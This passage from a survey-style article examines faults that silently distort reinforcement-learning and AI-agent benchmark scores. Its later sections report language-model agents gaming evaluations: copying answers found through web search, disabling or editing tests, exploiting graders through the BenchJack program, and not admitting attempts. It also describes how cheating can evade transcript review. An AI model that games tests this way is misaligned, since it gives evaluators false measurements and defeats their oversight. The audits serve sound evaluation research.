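Similarly, fixed starts may be the right test for a factory robot that picks up identical parts from the same place all day, provided that the parts and the robot's movements vary as little in the factory as in the simulator. Replaying a recorded movement on the real robot would test this. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) used replay as a baseline on seven real-world tasks. Demonstrations converted into robot movements could succeed on simpler tasks but often failed on harder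 ones with several steps. Policies trained with reinforcement learning outperformed plain replay by 67%. Memorised movements may therefore be good enough for some real jobs, but researchers usually use LIBERO scores to support broader claims about understanding scenes and following instructions.

SMAC fails the same test more clearly. A team can legitimately win one of its battles with an open-loop policy, but following a fixed script does not show that the team can cooperate with incomplete information, which SMAC was supposed to measure.

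### Current practice

Sticky actions are common in Atari research, and Blüml and colleagues describe a 25% chance of repeating the previous action as part of the established procedure. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) nevertheless call the most widely used benchmarks, including Atari, deterministic or nearly so, and consider sticky actions too narrow a remedy. In one of their tests, the ball in *Breakout* had a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it. Scores fell to 15% of their normal level, although the agents had trained in the altered game. Each setting had only three training runs, and one method's normal score varied from run to run by about two-thirds of its average, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

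The original SMAC is still in use four years after Ellis and colleagues published their results. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) reports that its method for communication between agents raised win rates on SMAC by 13%, and presents this as evidence of better coordination when each agent has only part of the information. The gain is much more convincing if it comes from scenarios like corridor, where open-loop agents failed, than if it comes from those where observations made no difference. An open-loop baseline in the same table would help readers judge how much of the gain depends on observations.

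Robotics researchers still use the standard LIBERO test alongside newer ones. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 98.35% on standard LIBERO, using each of the fixed starting arrangements once, and also tests its model on *LIBERO-Plus*. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) states that standard LIBERO tests the training distribution and that strong models exceed 95% there, so it relies mainly on *LIBERO-Plus* to compare methods. The same model can score very differently on the two tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated one model that scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO, 80.03% on *LIBERO-Plus* as a whole and 60.77% when the arm started in a different pose.

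## Faults that raise no error

Monaci and colleagues read FGPrompt's code and found that it had left sliding on. Few researchers read the code of every environment they use. If the agent learns and its final score looks plausible, they usually assume the software works. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that this is a mistake. In one, researchers deliberately broke working environments to see whether the results would reveal the faults. In the other, a team audited its own benchmark and found five defects, even though the results had looked plausible.

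### Breaking the link on purpose

Gou and Lu studied the link between an environment and the trainer. When they ran environments on a separate machine, they had taken the fact that the policy still learned as evidence that the link worked. To test whether that evidence was reliable, they wrote PlugRL, a protocol that turns everything crossing the link into explicit messages. The environment side sends an observation, the trainer replies with an action, and the environment side reports the reward and whether the episode has ended. A run through PlugRL on one machine is deterministic, so they could repeat it with the same seed, change one thing in the messages and attribute any difference to that change.

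They used PPO to train agents on Pendulum, on the simulated running and hopping robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Pusher, in which a seven-joint arm pushes an object to a goal. They injected 21 kinds of fault into the messages, or 23 on Hopper. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zeros, the value from the previous step, or the value from another copy of the environment. Others rounded a number, falsely signaled the end of an episode or skipped a step. The mildest version of each fault altered one value in the whole run, and the harshest altered every value it could affect.

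They then applied two checks similar to those researchers already use. The first, a learning-curve threshold, required the average return to rise by a set amount during training (500 points on Pendulum). The second compared the final return with those of ten fault-free runs that used other seeds, and counted a fault as caught if the return was more than three standard deviations from their mean.

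When only some values were wrong, the threshold caught at most 10% of runs on any task, and the comparison with other seeds caught at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the threshold missed more than half the runs. On Pendulum, for example, agents that received every reward one step late passed both checks with all three seeds tested.

Ordinary variation between runs hides the faults. One altered value leads to slightly different network weights, which lead to different actions and different experience, and the effect grows as training continues. But a new seed changes the result by a similar amount:

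| Task | Median change in final return from one altered value | Standard deviation between fault-free seeds | Runs caught by the threshold when every value was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 | 43% |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 | 35% |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 | 48% |
| Pusher | 0.7 | 1.9 | 33% |

An earlier experiment had the same problem with more agents. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, trained 20 agents for each fault, using two simple control tasks and three learning methods. One fault added noise to every reward. Comparing average scores missed it in all six combinations of task and method, and a statistical test on the scores detected it in only one. A more sensitive test, which measured the distance between the score distributions, detected it in two.

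### Most of the policies were still good

A check that misses a fault does little harm if the fault does not affect the agent. Gou and Lu therefore tested all 1,060 trained policies, including the fault-free ones, for 50 episodes each in a clean environment. Of the 728 runs that had a fault in the messages but passed both checks, 723 produced a policy that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. The other five, all on Pendulum, scored lower, and the researchers could not rule out unlucky seeds as the cause.

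Three standard deviations is a wide margin, so some of the 723 policies may have been a little worse. The tasks were also simple, with frequent rewards, and every agent learned by PPO from the same software library. Gou and Lu warn that the faults might do more damage where rewards are rare, episodes are long or the agent has to interpret images. They chose the faults themselves, partly to match faults that had occurred in real libraries. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) worked more systematically, collecting real faults from code repositories and designing artificial ones to match. Neither approach shows how common such faults are in published research.

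A learning algorithm that tolerates a few wrong values is useful to someone who only wants a working policy, but less so to someone reading a results table, because a fault can change the number reported for a policy without changing the policy itself.

### A perfect score for a useless policy

The clearest example is the run, described earlier, in which Gou and Lu set every Pendulum reward to zero. The log showed a return of 0, the best possible, but the policies' true returns were between −1,196 and −1,639. On Pusher, the log also showed a perfect 0 for policies that scored between −99 and −129. Anyone who copied the final logged return into a table would have reported a perfect score for an agent that had learned nothing.

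Both checks caught this fault on Pendulum. The logged return was 0 throughout, so it never rose by the required 500 points, and it was also too far from the scores of the fault-free runs. A milder version would be harder to notice. If a policy truly scores −200 and the software loses 10% of its rewards, the logged return will be about −180. This error is less than two standard deviations between seeds, and it makes the agent look better.

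A fault that raises no error is most likely to mislead when it affects only one side of a comparison. If one research group's software drops some penalties and another's doesn't, the resulting gap in scores will look like a difference between their methods.

### The step ledger

Gou and Lu recommend checking the run itself instead of its outcome. Their main tool is a step ledger, which records the exchange between the environment and the trainer from both sides. A small program around the environment logs each observation the environment sends, each action it receives and each result it returns, and a second program does the same for the trainer. The two records should be identical, so the first mismatch shows the step, the copy of the environment and the type of value where something went wrong.

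In principle, the ledger must catch every fault in the link, because such a fault is by definition a difference between what one side sent and what the other received. In the experiment, it caught every fault in all 585 faulty runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher, and raised no false alarms in 81 fault-free runs. It added a median of 3% to the training time on Pendulum. With the environment on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation, it caught all 21 kinds of fault after a single altered value. The ledger was not run on HalfCheetah.

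Another possible check is whether two runs with the same seed end with exactly the same network weights. This was nearly as sensitive, since 888 of 900 faulty runs ended with different weights from the matching fault-free runs. In the other 12, the trainer never read the altered value. Unlike the ledger, this check needs a fault-free run to compare with and doesn't work across machines, where tiny differences in arithmetic soon lead to different weights.

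The ledger cannot detect faults that occur inside the environment or after the data reach the trainer. If a physics engine computes the wrong force, both records will contain the same wrong result. A grader can also fail without raising an error. The ledger also missed two faults that Gou and Lu had put into the trainer's log, one that left out the first reward of each episode and one that counted each episode a step short. They caught both by keeping a separate list of episode lengths and returns next to the environment and comparing it with the log. A list kept on the trainer's side would not have caught faults in the messages, since it would have recorded the altered values.

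### Faults in real libraries

The faults in the log were copies of the real fault in Gymnasium 1.3 mentioned earlier. When several copies of an environment run side by side, the software has to reset each copy that finishes an episode before that copy can continue. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) explains that Gymnasium can do this on the next step, on the same step, or only when the user's code asks for it. The article lists the tool that records episode returns as compatible with all three modes.

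Gou and Lu tested this tool on an environment where each episode lasted five steps and gave rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so every return should have been 15. In same-step mode, the tool recorded 15 for the first episode in each copy of the environment and 14 for all later ones, because it dropped their first reward. Same-step mode is not the default, but versions of Gymnasium before 1.0 worked that way, so code written for them may well depend on it. The developers fixed the fault in version 1.4.

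In an episode with 1,000 equal rewards, losing one changes the return by only 0.1%. Dropping a reward lowers the score if the reward is positive and raises it if the reward is a penalty, as in Pendulum.

Users and developers had reported similar faults in other libraries, mostly those for several agents. Agents that take turns or leave early make the bookkeeping more complicated:

| Software | Fault |
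|---|---|
| RLlib | An agent with no last observation got a reward of 0 instead of its real reward |
| RLlib 2.53 | For agents that shared a network, the log showed one agent's return instead of the total |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Rewards that an agent earned while its opponent moved disappeared |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | A conversion tool turned some continuous actions into whole numbers |
| SuperSuit | Data from a new episode overwrote the last observation of the old one |
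| MAPPO's code for SMACv2 | The trainer learned from filler steps for dead soldiers as if they were real |

Gou and Lu do not trace any of these faults to a published score, so how much the faults distorted results remains unknown. They do show that the injected faults were realistic.

Environments also contain silent errors. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) report that version 1.3, released in April, fixed the rainy-weather option in the game Taxi, which had not worked as documented. The option had been available since June 2025. The developers gave the corrected game a new version number, so researchers can tell old results from new ones. They could not do this when Meta-World's reward function changed.

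### Five defects in a charging benchmark

In the second study, *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark for faults that nobody had planted. The benchmark tests agents that assign electric vehicles to charging stations in simulations of Rabat and Tangier at three times of day. It compares five agents: one that acts at random, one that follows hand-written rules and three that learn. It measures waiting time, the share of charging sessions completed, the energy delivered and the number of vehicles served.

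The team found five defects. It counted a problem as a defect only after tracing it to specific code, reproducing it and writing a test to stop it coming back.

The most visible fault was in the count of rejected vehicles. A vehicle that couldn't get a place at a station should have counted as one rejection, but the code counted it again every simulated second. In one set of 55 episodes, the count averaged 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 vehicles were on the road. Not every vehicle asked to charge, so the count was inflated by a factor of at least 125. The average inflation factor for the four non-random agents ranged from 94 to 103 in Rabat and from 9 to 12.5 in Tangier. Each repeat also added another penalty to the experience that the agents learned from. Comparing the number of rejections with the number of vehicles would have exposed the defect at once.

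Another defect caused the learning agents to be rewarded differently. The reward included a penalty for long detours. For the two neural-network agents, the code had already scaled the distance to between 0 and 1, but when a vehicle finished charging, the reward function divided that number by 10,000 again. The penalty could therefore never exceed 0.0001 and had practically no effect. The third learning agent, which stored its estimates in a table, received the distance in metres and got the full penalty. Comparisons between this agent and the other two therefore partly reflected the difference in rewards.

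A third defect spoiled an experiment on the reward itself. The team compared agents with and without a set of changes, one of which limited rewards to between −2 and +1. The code applied this limit even when the changes were supposed to be off, so the baseline agents also received one of the changes.

The documentation also described 17 inputs to the agents, including four about the power available at the stations, but the networks received only 13. The team trained matching agents with 13 and 17 inputs and compared their actions in 499 recorded situations. The actions differed about 16% of the time, though the team found no statistically significant difference in the final results.

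### One seed, different worlds

The remaining defect undermined every comparison that relied on matched seeds. The environment and the agents drew from the same random number generator, which returns the next number in its sequence at each request.

Suppose the agent and the environment draw from the same random sequence, which begins 0.62, 0.05, 0.91, and a station breaks down if the environment draws a number below 0.1. An agent that needs one random number to act takes 0.62, so the environment draws 0.05 and the station fails. An agent that needs two takes 0.62 and 0.05, so the environment draws 0.91 and the station stays open. The two agents face different conditions even though both runs started from the same seed.

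In the charging benchmark, a DQN agent drew up to 64 random numbers each time it learned, while the random agent drew one. The team compared 42 pairs of past runs in which the DQN agents had the same seed but different reward functions. Traffic demand, which had its own generator, matched in every pair, but the pattern of station failures never did, and over 15 episodes the totals differed by as many as 16 failures.

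When an agent and its environment share a random number generator, two agents can face different conditions even if they behave identically. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two agents that differ only in the size of their neural networks. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so when the environment then draws a starting position, the two agents start in different places. This adds noise that averages out over many runs, but with only a few seeds one agent can win because it had easier conditions.

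The noise can be expensive. If A and B are the scores of two agents with the same seed, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if hard seeds are hard for both agents. Suppose each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, the difference has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 − 160), or about 6.3 points. If the shared generator destroys the correlation, the figure rises to about 14.1, and researchers need five times as many runs for the same precision.

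The usual remedy is to give the environment its own random number generator. This is enough if the environment draws the same number of values whatever the agent does. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes what can otherwise go wrong in epidemic simulations. If the program draws one extra number for each person who receives a placebo vaccine, every later infection and recovery gets a different random number, and the placebo appears to change who falls ill. Using a separate generator for each kind of event reduces the problem, but an extra draw can still shift the later numbers within that kind. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3", so the order in which the program processes events no longer affects the numbers.

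### Correcting the generator

Moumni and colleagues had compared two reward functions for the DQN agent, using seven seeds in each of six scenarios, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. They then gave station failures their own random-number generator and tested whether this changed the conclusion. They ran both reward functions in two of the scenarios, with the shared generator and with separate ones, for 56 runs in total.

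The 56 runs formed 28 pairs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in the generator. In every pair, the sequence of station failures during training differed between the two runs, so the defect changed what the agents experienced. It did not detectably change the comparison between the reward functions. Across eight tests, the smallest p-value before correction was 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

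This is weak reassurance, because the corrected tests could not have found a significant difference. With seven seeds, the test cannot produce a p-value below 2/128, or about 0.016, even if all seven agree. With eight tests, the team's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The original comparison, with its 24 tests, had the same problem. Moumni and colleagues describe the result as a failure to detect an effect, not proof that there is none, and do not extend it to other comparisons that used the shared generator. There was also no significant difference to overturn in this case, and a narrow win for one agent might not survive the same fix.

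### An eight-item checklist

The team turned its experience into eight checks, none of which requires rerunning a full set of experiments:

1. With the same seed, every agent gets the same sequence of environment events.
2. Switching off an optional change switches off all its side effects.
3. For a known input, each part of the reward falls within its stated range.
4. A rejection that lasts many time steps counts once.
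5. The number of inputs is the same in the documentation, the environment and the network.
6. For the same event, every agent's reward contains the same active parts.
7. With an optional change off, the software exactly reproduces a stored result from before the change.
8. Each repair gets its own quick test before the next full experiment.

After any repair, the team starts again from the first check because fixing one fault can cause another. The sixth check is incomplete because the team hasn't decided how similar in size the rewards must be. Several checks restate familiar advice. For example, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* already recommended separate seeds for the agent and the environment, though it was the only one of the ten related works reviewed by Moumni and colleagues that reported using them.

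The team wrote the checklist with the five original defects in mind, so those defects can't count as evidence that it works. A later round of work on the same benchmark was a fairer test. The checks exposed two new defects. One crashed the program, so it was not a silent fault. The other kept vehicles at the stations after they had finished charging. Every station stayed full for 585 consecutive episode records, and the team noticed only when it compared the agent's records with the simulator's own.

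Three more defects, which the checklist did not cover, turned up in the same round. In one, the program ignored a setting and simulated all three times of day instead of the one planned. The team has so far used the checklist only on its own code, where it already knew what kinds of mistakes to expect.

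## Audits of scoring code and of agents' transcripts

Moumni and colleagues audited their own benchmark, but other teams have audited popular benchmarks from many developers. Some tested whether an agent could get a high score without doing the task. Others read transcripts of past runs to see whether agents had cheated this way. The findings can differ because an agent may work honestly even when the grader is easy to fool.

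### Attacking the graders

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for faults in a benchmark. BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the grader handles something a tested agent can influence. It then searches those points for known types of fault and writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official software, using only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

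The researchers tried this on ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, covering programming, web browsing, desktop software and other fields. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Only AgentBench, a mixed collection, stayed below 90%. BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, which fall into eight classes:

| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Missing isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change how grading works |
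| Answers within reach | The agent can open a file or web page that contains the solution |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs code or commands that the agent supplied |
| Persuadable judge | A language model does the grading, and text in the answer can sway it |
| Weak text matching | An answer gets credit for containing certain words |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task or, at worst, never reads the answer |
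| Unverified reports | The grader accepts test results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights |

In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was missing isolation, unverified reports or both. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to the damage. Missing isolation was less common than some other classes of flaw, but it often exposed all the tasks.

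The same group, at the University of California, Berkeley, had audited eight benchmarks a month earlier. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a task. BenchJack later scored over 90% on OSWorld, so one failed or partly successful attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound.

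These scores measure what a well-informed attacker can do. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and an instruction to cheat, and an agent in an ordinary test has neither. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) mentions another audit, which covered 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks and found that 16% were hackable from the task description alone.

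### Repairing what the attack found

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Benchmarks that run the agent and the grader in the same process, for example, need a new design, because a patch can close one route between the two and leave others open.

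The researchers then alternated attack and repair for three rounds on the four benchmarks that had responded best. The hackable share fell to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit. The attacker and the repairer were both built on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws.

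Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI found the same problem in three repairs of their own. After they blocked a recorded exploit, agents could still reach the protected information by another route. They now run new agents on each repaired task and review any passes. They also check that honest solutions still earn full credit, because a repair that stops every exploit but also makes the task impossible would otherwise look like a success.

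### An agent that does nothing

An agent can sometimes pass without attacking anything. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. The checklist distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that an agent gets a passing grade only if it completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

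τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Some of its customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns empty replies never changes the database, so it passes all these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline section, on which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

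The comparison doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent was useless. If it failed every impossible request, its 35% score means it solved 56% of the possible ones (35/62). If it handled nearly all the impossible requests correctly, it may have solved none of the possible ones. Separate scores for the two groups would show how well it did on each, and running a do-nothing agent first would have shown that separate scores were needed.

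Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could have scored 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, because agents had write access to the hidden tests. When they rechecked kernels from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, they found a fault that did affect a real agent's results. KernelBench had varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or memory layout, so it passed kernels that would have failed on other inputs. The share graded as correct was 31 percentage points too high.

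The checklist also helped improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for a certain command without checking that the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5%. For another type, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the developers suspected a bug. They found a shortcut to the server the grader was watching, and closing it reduced success rates by 10%.

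### What agents did in recorded runs

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, describes how it searched its stored transcripts from earlier tests for cheating. Several language models read each transcript together with the intended solution and rated from 1 to 10 their confidence that it showed cheating. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, after people had checked every one in which cheating led to a pass.

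Hamin and Edelman, who summarised the results for CAISI, distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring. They give these figures as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
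| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests by disabling checks in the code or writing special cases for them | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

The CVE-Bench cases came mainly from a few tasks with loopholes that several models found. One of those models was GPT-4o, which was far from the strongest CAISI tested, so some exploits require little skill.

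Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but none succeeded. In eight SWE-bench tasks, o4-mini edited the test files, but the grader restored the originals before scoring. A model's tendency to cheat therefore affects its score only where the grader can be exploited.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of attempts of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in the scores they have reported.

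### Why the estimates range from 0.3% to 37.1%

The security company Dreadnode got a much higher figure on Cybench. Its study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), gave 22 models the same 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into a system or analyse a file to find a hidden string. The puzzles came from public competitions, and the agents had a web search tool.

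The researchers ran every model on every puzzle with three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. One set had no rule about cheating. Another told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. The third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. A language model audited each transcript, a program searched for suspicious commands the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

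Without a rule, agents passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). The audit found cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Counting only the other 132 passes gives a "solve rate" of 26.1%. An earlier audit called Meerkat had found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), and CAISI had found it in 0.3% of logs.

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs, including failed ones. On that basis, Dreadnode's figure falls from 37.1% to 15.4% (78/506). Meerkat and Dreadnode both divided by successful runs, so the elevenfold difference between their figures doesn't come from the choice of denominator.

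Different definitions of cheating explain some of the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the agent searched for the puzzle or competition by name, even if nothing showed that it opened a solution. Meerkat counted only confirmed downloads of solutions. Dreadnode also counted attempts to read answers from the agent's own test machine.

The choice of models also matters. CAISI tested at least 14 on Cybench, and all four successful lookups it found came from GPT-5 and o3, which were among the newest. Most of Dreadnode's models are newer still. Both tests included DeepSeek-R1-0528, and neither audit found a case of it looking up an answer. Dreadnode also supplied a ready-made search tool, while the CAISI agents that searched had to write their own commands to reach the web. CAISI used all 40 Cybench puzzles, and Dreadnode used only the 23 of medium difficulty.

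Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators may have suppressed cheating by forbidding it. This doesn't fit CAISI. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its Cybench instructions had no rule against looking up answers either. Instructions did make a large difference within Dreadnode's own experiment:

| Instructions | Passes | Cheated passes | Share of passes | Share of all runs |
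|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| Rule against cheating | 204 | 30 | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| Rule and threat of failure | 185 | 11 | 5.9% | 2.2% |

One of the planned combinations is missing from the middle row because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything.

Other audits define cheating differently. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, lets agents reuse public code but counts deliberate exploits even if the agent later undoes them. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates runs in which the agent took a step towards an exploit, runs in which it submitted work containing one, and runs in which that work passed. Its figure of 13.8% of 1,300 runs includes attempts, so it can't be compared with the share of passes obtained by cheating.

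### Looking up an answer and exploiting a fault

Dreadnode's 37.1% comes mostly from web search rather than bugs. Of the 167 runs without a rule in which an agent tried to cheat, 161 involved web search, 15 involved probing the test machine, and 9 involved both. The search tool worked as intended, so the remedy for lookups is to restrict web access or use unpublished puzzles, not to repair the grader.

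"Cheating" is also a harsh word for using a tool that the researchers supplied and no rule forbade. CAISI's *Background* avoids this objection by defining cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the model understood. By that standard, a copied answer produces a false measurement even if the model did nothing wrong. Web access can also be legitimate. CAISI's agents mostly used it to install software, and some consulted documentation or a public database of factored numbers.

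Stricter instructions mainly reduced web cheating. Between the first and third sets, runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs that probed the test machine rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never probed the machine began to do so. An evaluator who blocks web search might see a similar shift, which would make faults in the setup more important.

Removing cheated passes also overcorrects, because an agent that copied an answer might have solved the puzzle without it. When the instructions forbade cheating, the average solve rate, excluding cheated passes, rose from 26.1% to 36.0%, and with the threat of failure it was 34.4%. The models could therefore probably solve about 35% of the puzzles without cheating, which makes the original pass rate of 41.5% about 6 points too high, rather than the 15 points suggested by subtracting cheated passes. GPT-5.4 had the most inflated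 score by the researchers' measure, with only two clean passes out of ten, but it solved nine puzzles cleanly when given a rule against cheating.

Wang and colleagues write that IQuest-Coder took roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench Verified from later commits, yet its corrected score was only 5.2 points lower. The model evidently could have solved most of those tasks itself.

### How often published passes were unearned

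The best evidence about published scores comes from audits of leaderboard runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined public runs of five agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They traced each answer to see whether the agent had computed it, read it in a legitimate source or written it down without doing either. At most 19 of 180 passes failed this check. Luck was a bigger problem, since 68 of the passes came on tasks that the same agent failed on another attempt.

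BenchJack got a near-perfect score on an older version of Terminal-Bench, so most of a grader's passes may be earned even if an attacker can beat it almost every time. But Sediqin and colleagues traced only answer values, so their check doesn't detect a program written just to satisfy the tests, which is a more likely way to cheat on such tasks.

On other benchmarks the share was far higher. Luo and colleagues reviewed 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. They recorded a violation only if the transcript showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating affected its grade or was meant to. On SWE-bench Pro, they counted the share of passed tasks on which a model had at least one violation:

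| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the violations exploited a flaw in the benchmark, especially the leaked project history. Settings varied between runs, so part of the difference between models may come from what each could access. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues report violation rates of about 1% to 13%.

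Some developers now repair benchmarks before using them. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that agents could cheat on all four of the agent benchmarks it uses, through leaked history or web search. The developers removed the history, then tested their two models and found no significant cheating in the transcripts.

### Whether a hackable benchmark can still rank agents

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, which requires only a correct ranking. BenchJack's scores came from a program instructed to cheat. If ordinary agents rarely cheat, or all cheat about equally, a hackable benchmark could still rank them correctly.

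Some models cheat more than others on SWE-bench Pro. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than its predecessor, and Luo and colleagues had found violations by the older model on 12 of them. Most of the difference came from the newer model cheating less, but a reader who saw only the scores would conclude that it was worse at programming. CAISI notes more generally that loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

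Dreadnode's results support the objection more. If the runs with a rule against cheating are the best guide to honest ability, the raw scores ranked the models quite well. Across the 21 models with valid runs, the number of passes without a rule has a correlation of 0.86 with the number of clean solves under the rule. The number of clean solves without a rule, supposedly the more honest measure, has a correlation of only 0.72. If the runs with the threat of failure are used as the guide instead, the correlations are 0.93 and 0.86.

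The audited score can be misleading, as it was for Claude Opus 4.8. With no rule against cheating, the model passed 19 puzzles, one fewer than the leader, but removing its 11 cheated passes dropped it to eighth place. With the rule, it solved 20 puzzles cleanly, more than any other model. With the threat of failure, it solved 14.

These comparisons are rough, because each model tried each puzzle once per set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's total by about four puzzles. The comparisons also don't support claims about absolute ability, because a security team could know the correct ranking without knowing whether the best model solves 35% or 80% of such puzzles.

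We can't assume that raw scores rank security agents correctly when some agents cheat. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that finding a weakness in a test environment takes the same skill that a security benchmark tries to measure. Better hackers would then also be better at cheating, which could leave the ranking intact. But neither Kouremetis and colleagues nor AISI found a clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

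### What transcript reviews miss

A transcript review can show whether an agent cheated only if the cheating leaves a trace. Sediqin and colleagues tested this by planting correct answers in runs that their check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 planted answers that had no source in the transcript, but only 2 of 45 that were written by code the agent ran. An agent that puts a copied number into a short program and runs it will therefore usually pass the check.

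Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for an audit. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempt either.

The language model that Dreadnode used to review transcripts overlooked signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, so the researchers added the program that searches for suspicious commands. Human reviewers also disagreed in some cases. Two members of Luo's team independently judged whether the pass was earned in 39 transcripts. They agreed on 34, and one of them was consistently stricter.

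Many developers don't report any review, and this is the largest gap. Kouremetis and colleagues checked documents from the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) evaluate their models' cybersecurity skills, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic had called Cybench "saturated" based on pass rates near 100%. For a later model, it excluded cheated runs from its software engineering scores but did not report doing the same for cybersecurity.

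## Published scores recomputed from their records

A leaderboard can publish a wrong score even if every agent behaved honestly, because the software that grades and stores the runs may not follow the benchmark's rules. An auditor can check for this by applying those rules to the stored record of each run and comparing the result with the published score. No agent runs again, so luck in an agent's behaviour can't explain a difference, which must come from the grading, the record-keeping or the auditor's own code.

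Recomputing a score from its records cannot correct for a bug that changed what the agent saw. In that case, the recorded actions are reactions to a faulty environment, and only a new run can show what the agent would have done in a correct one.

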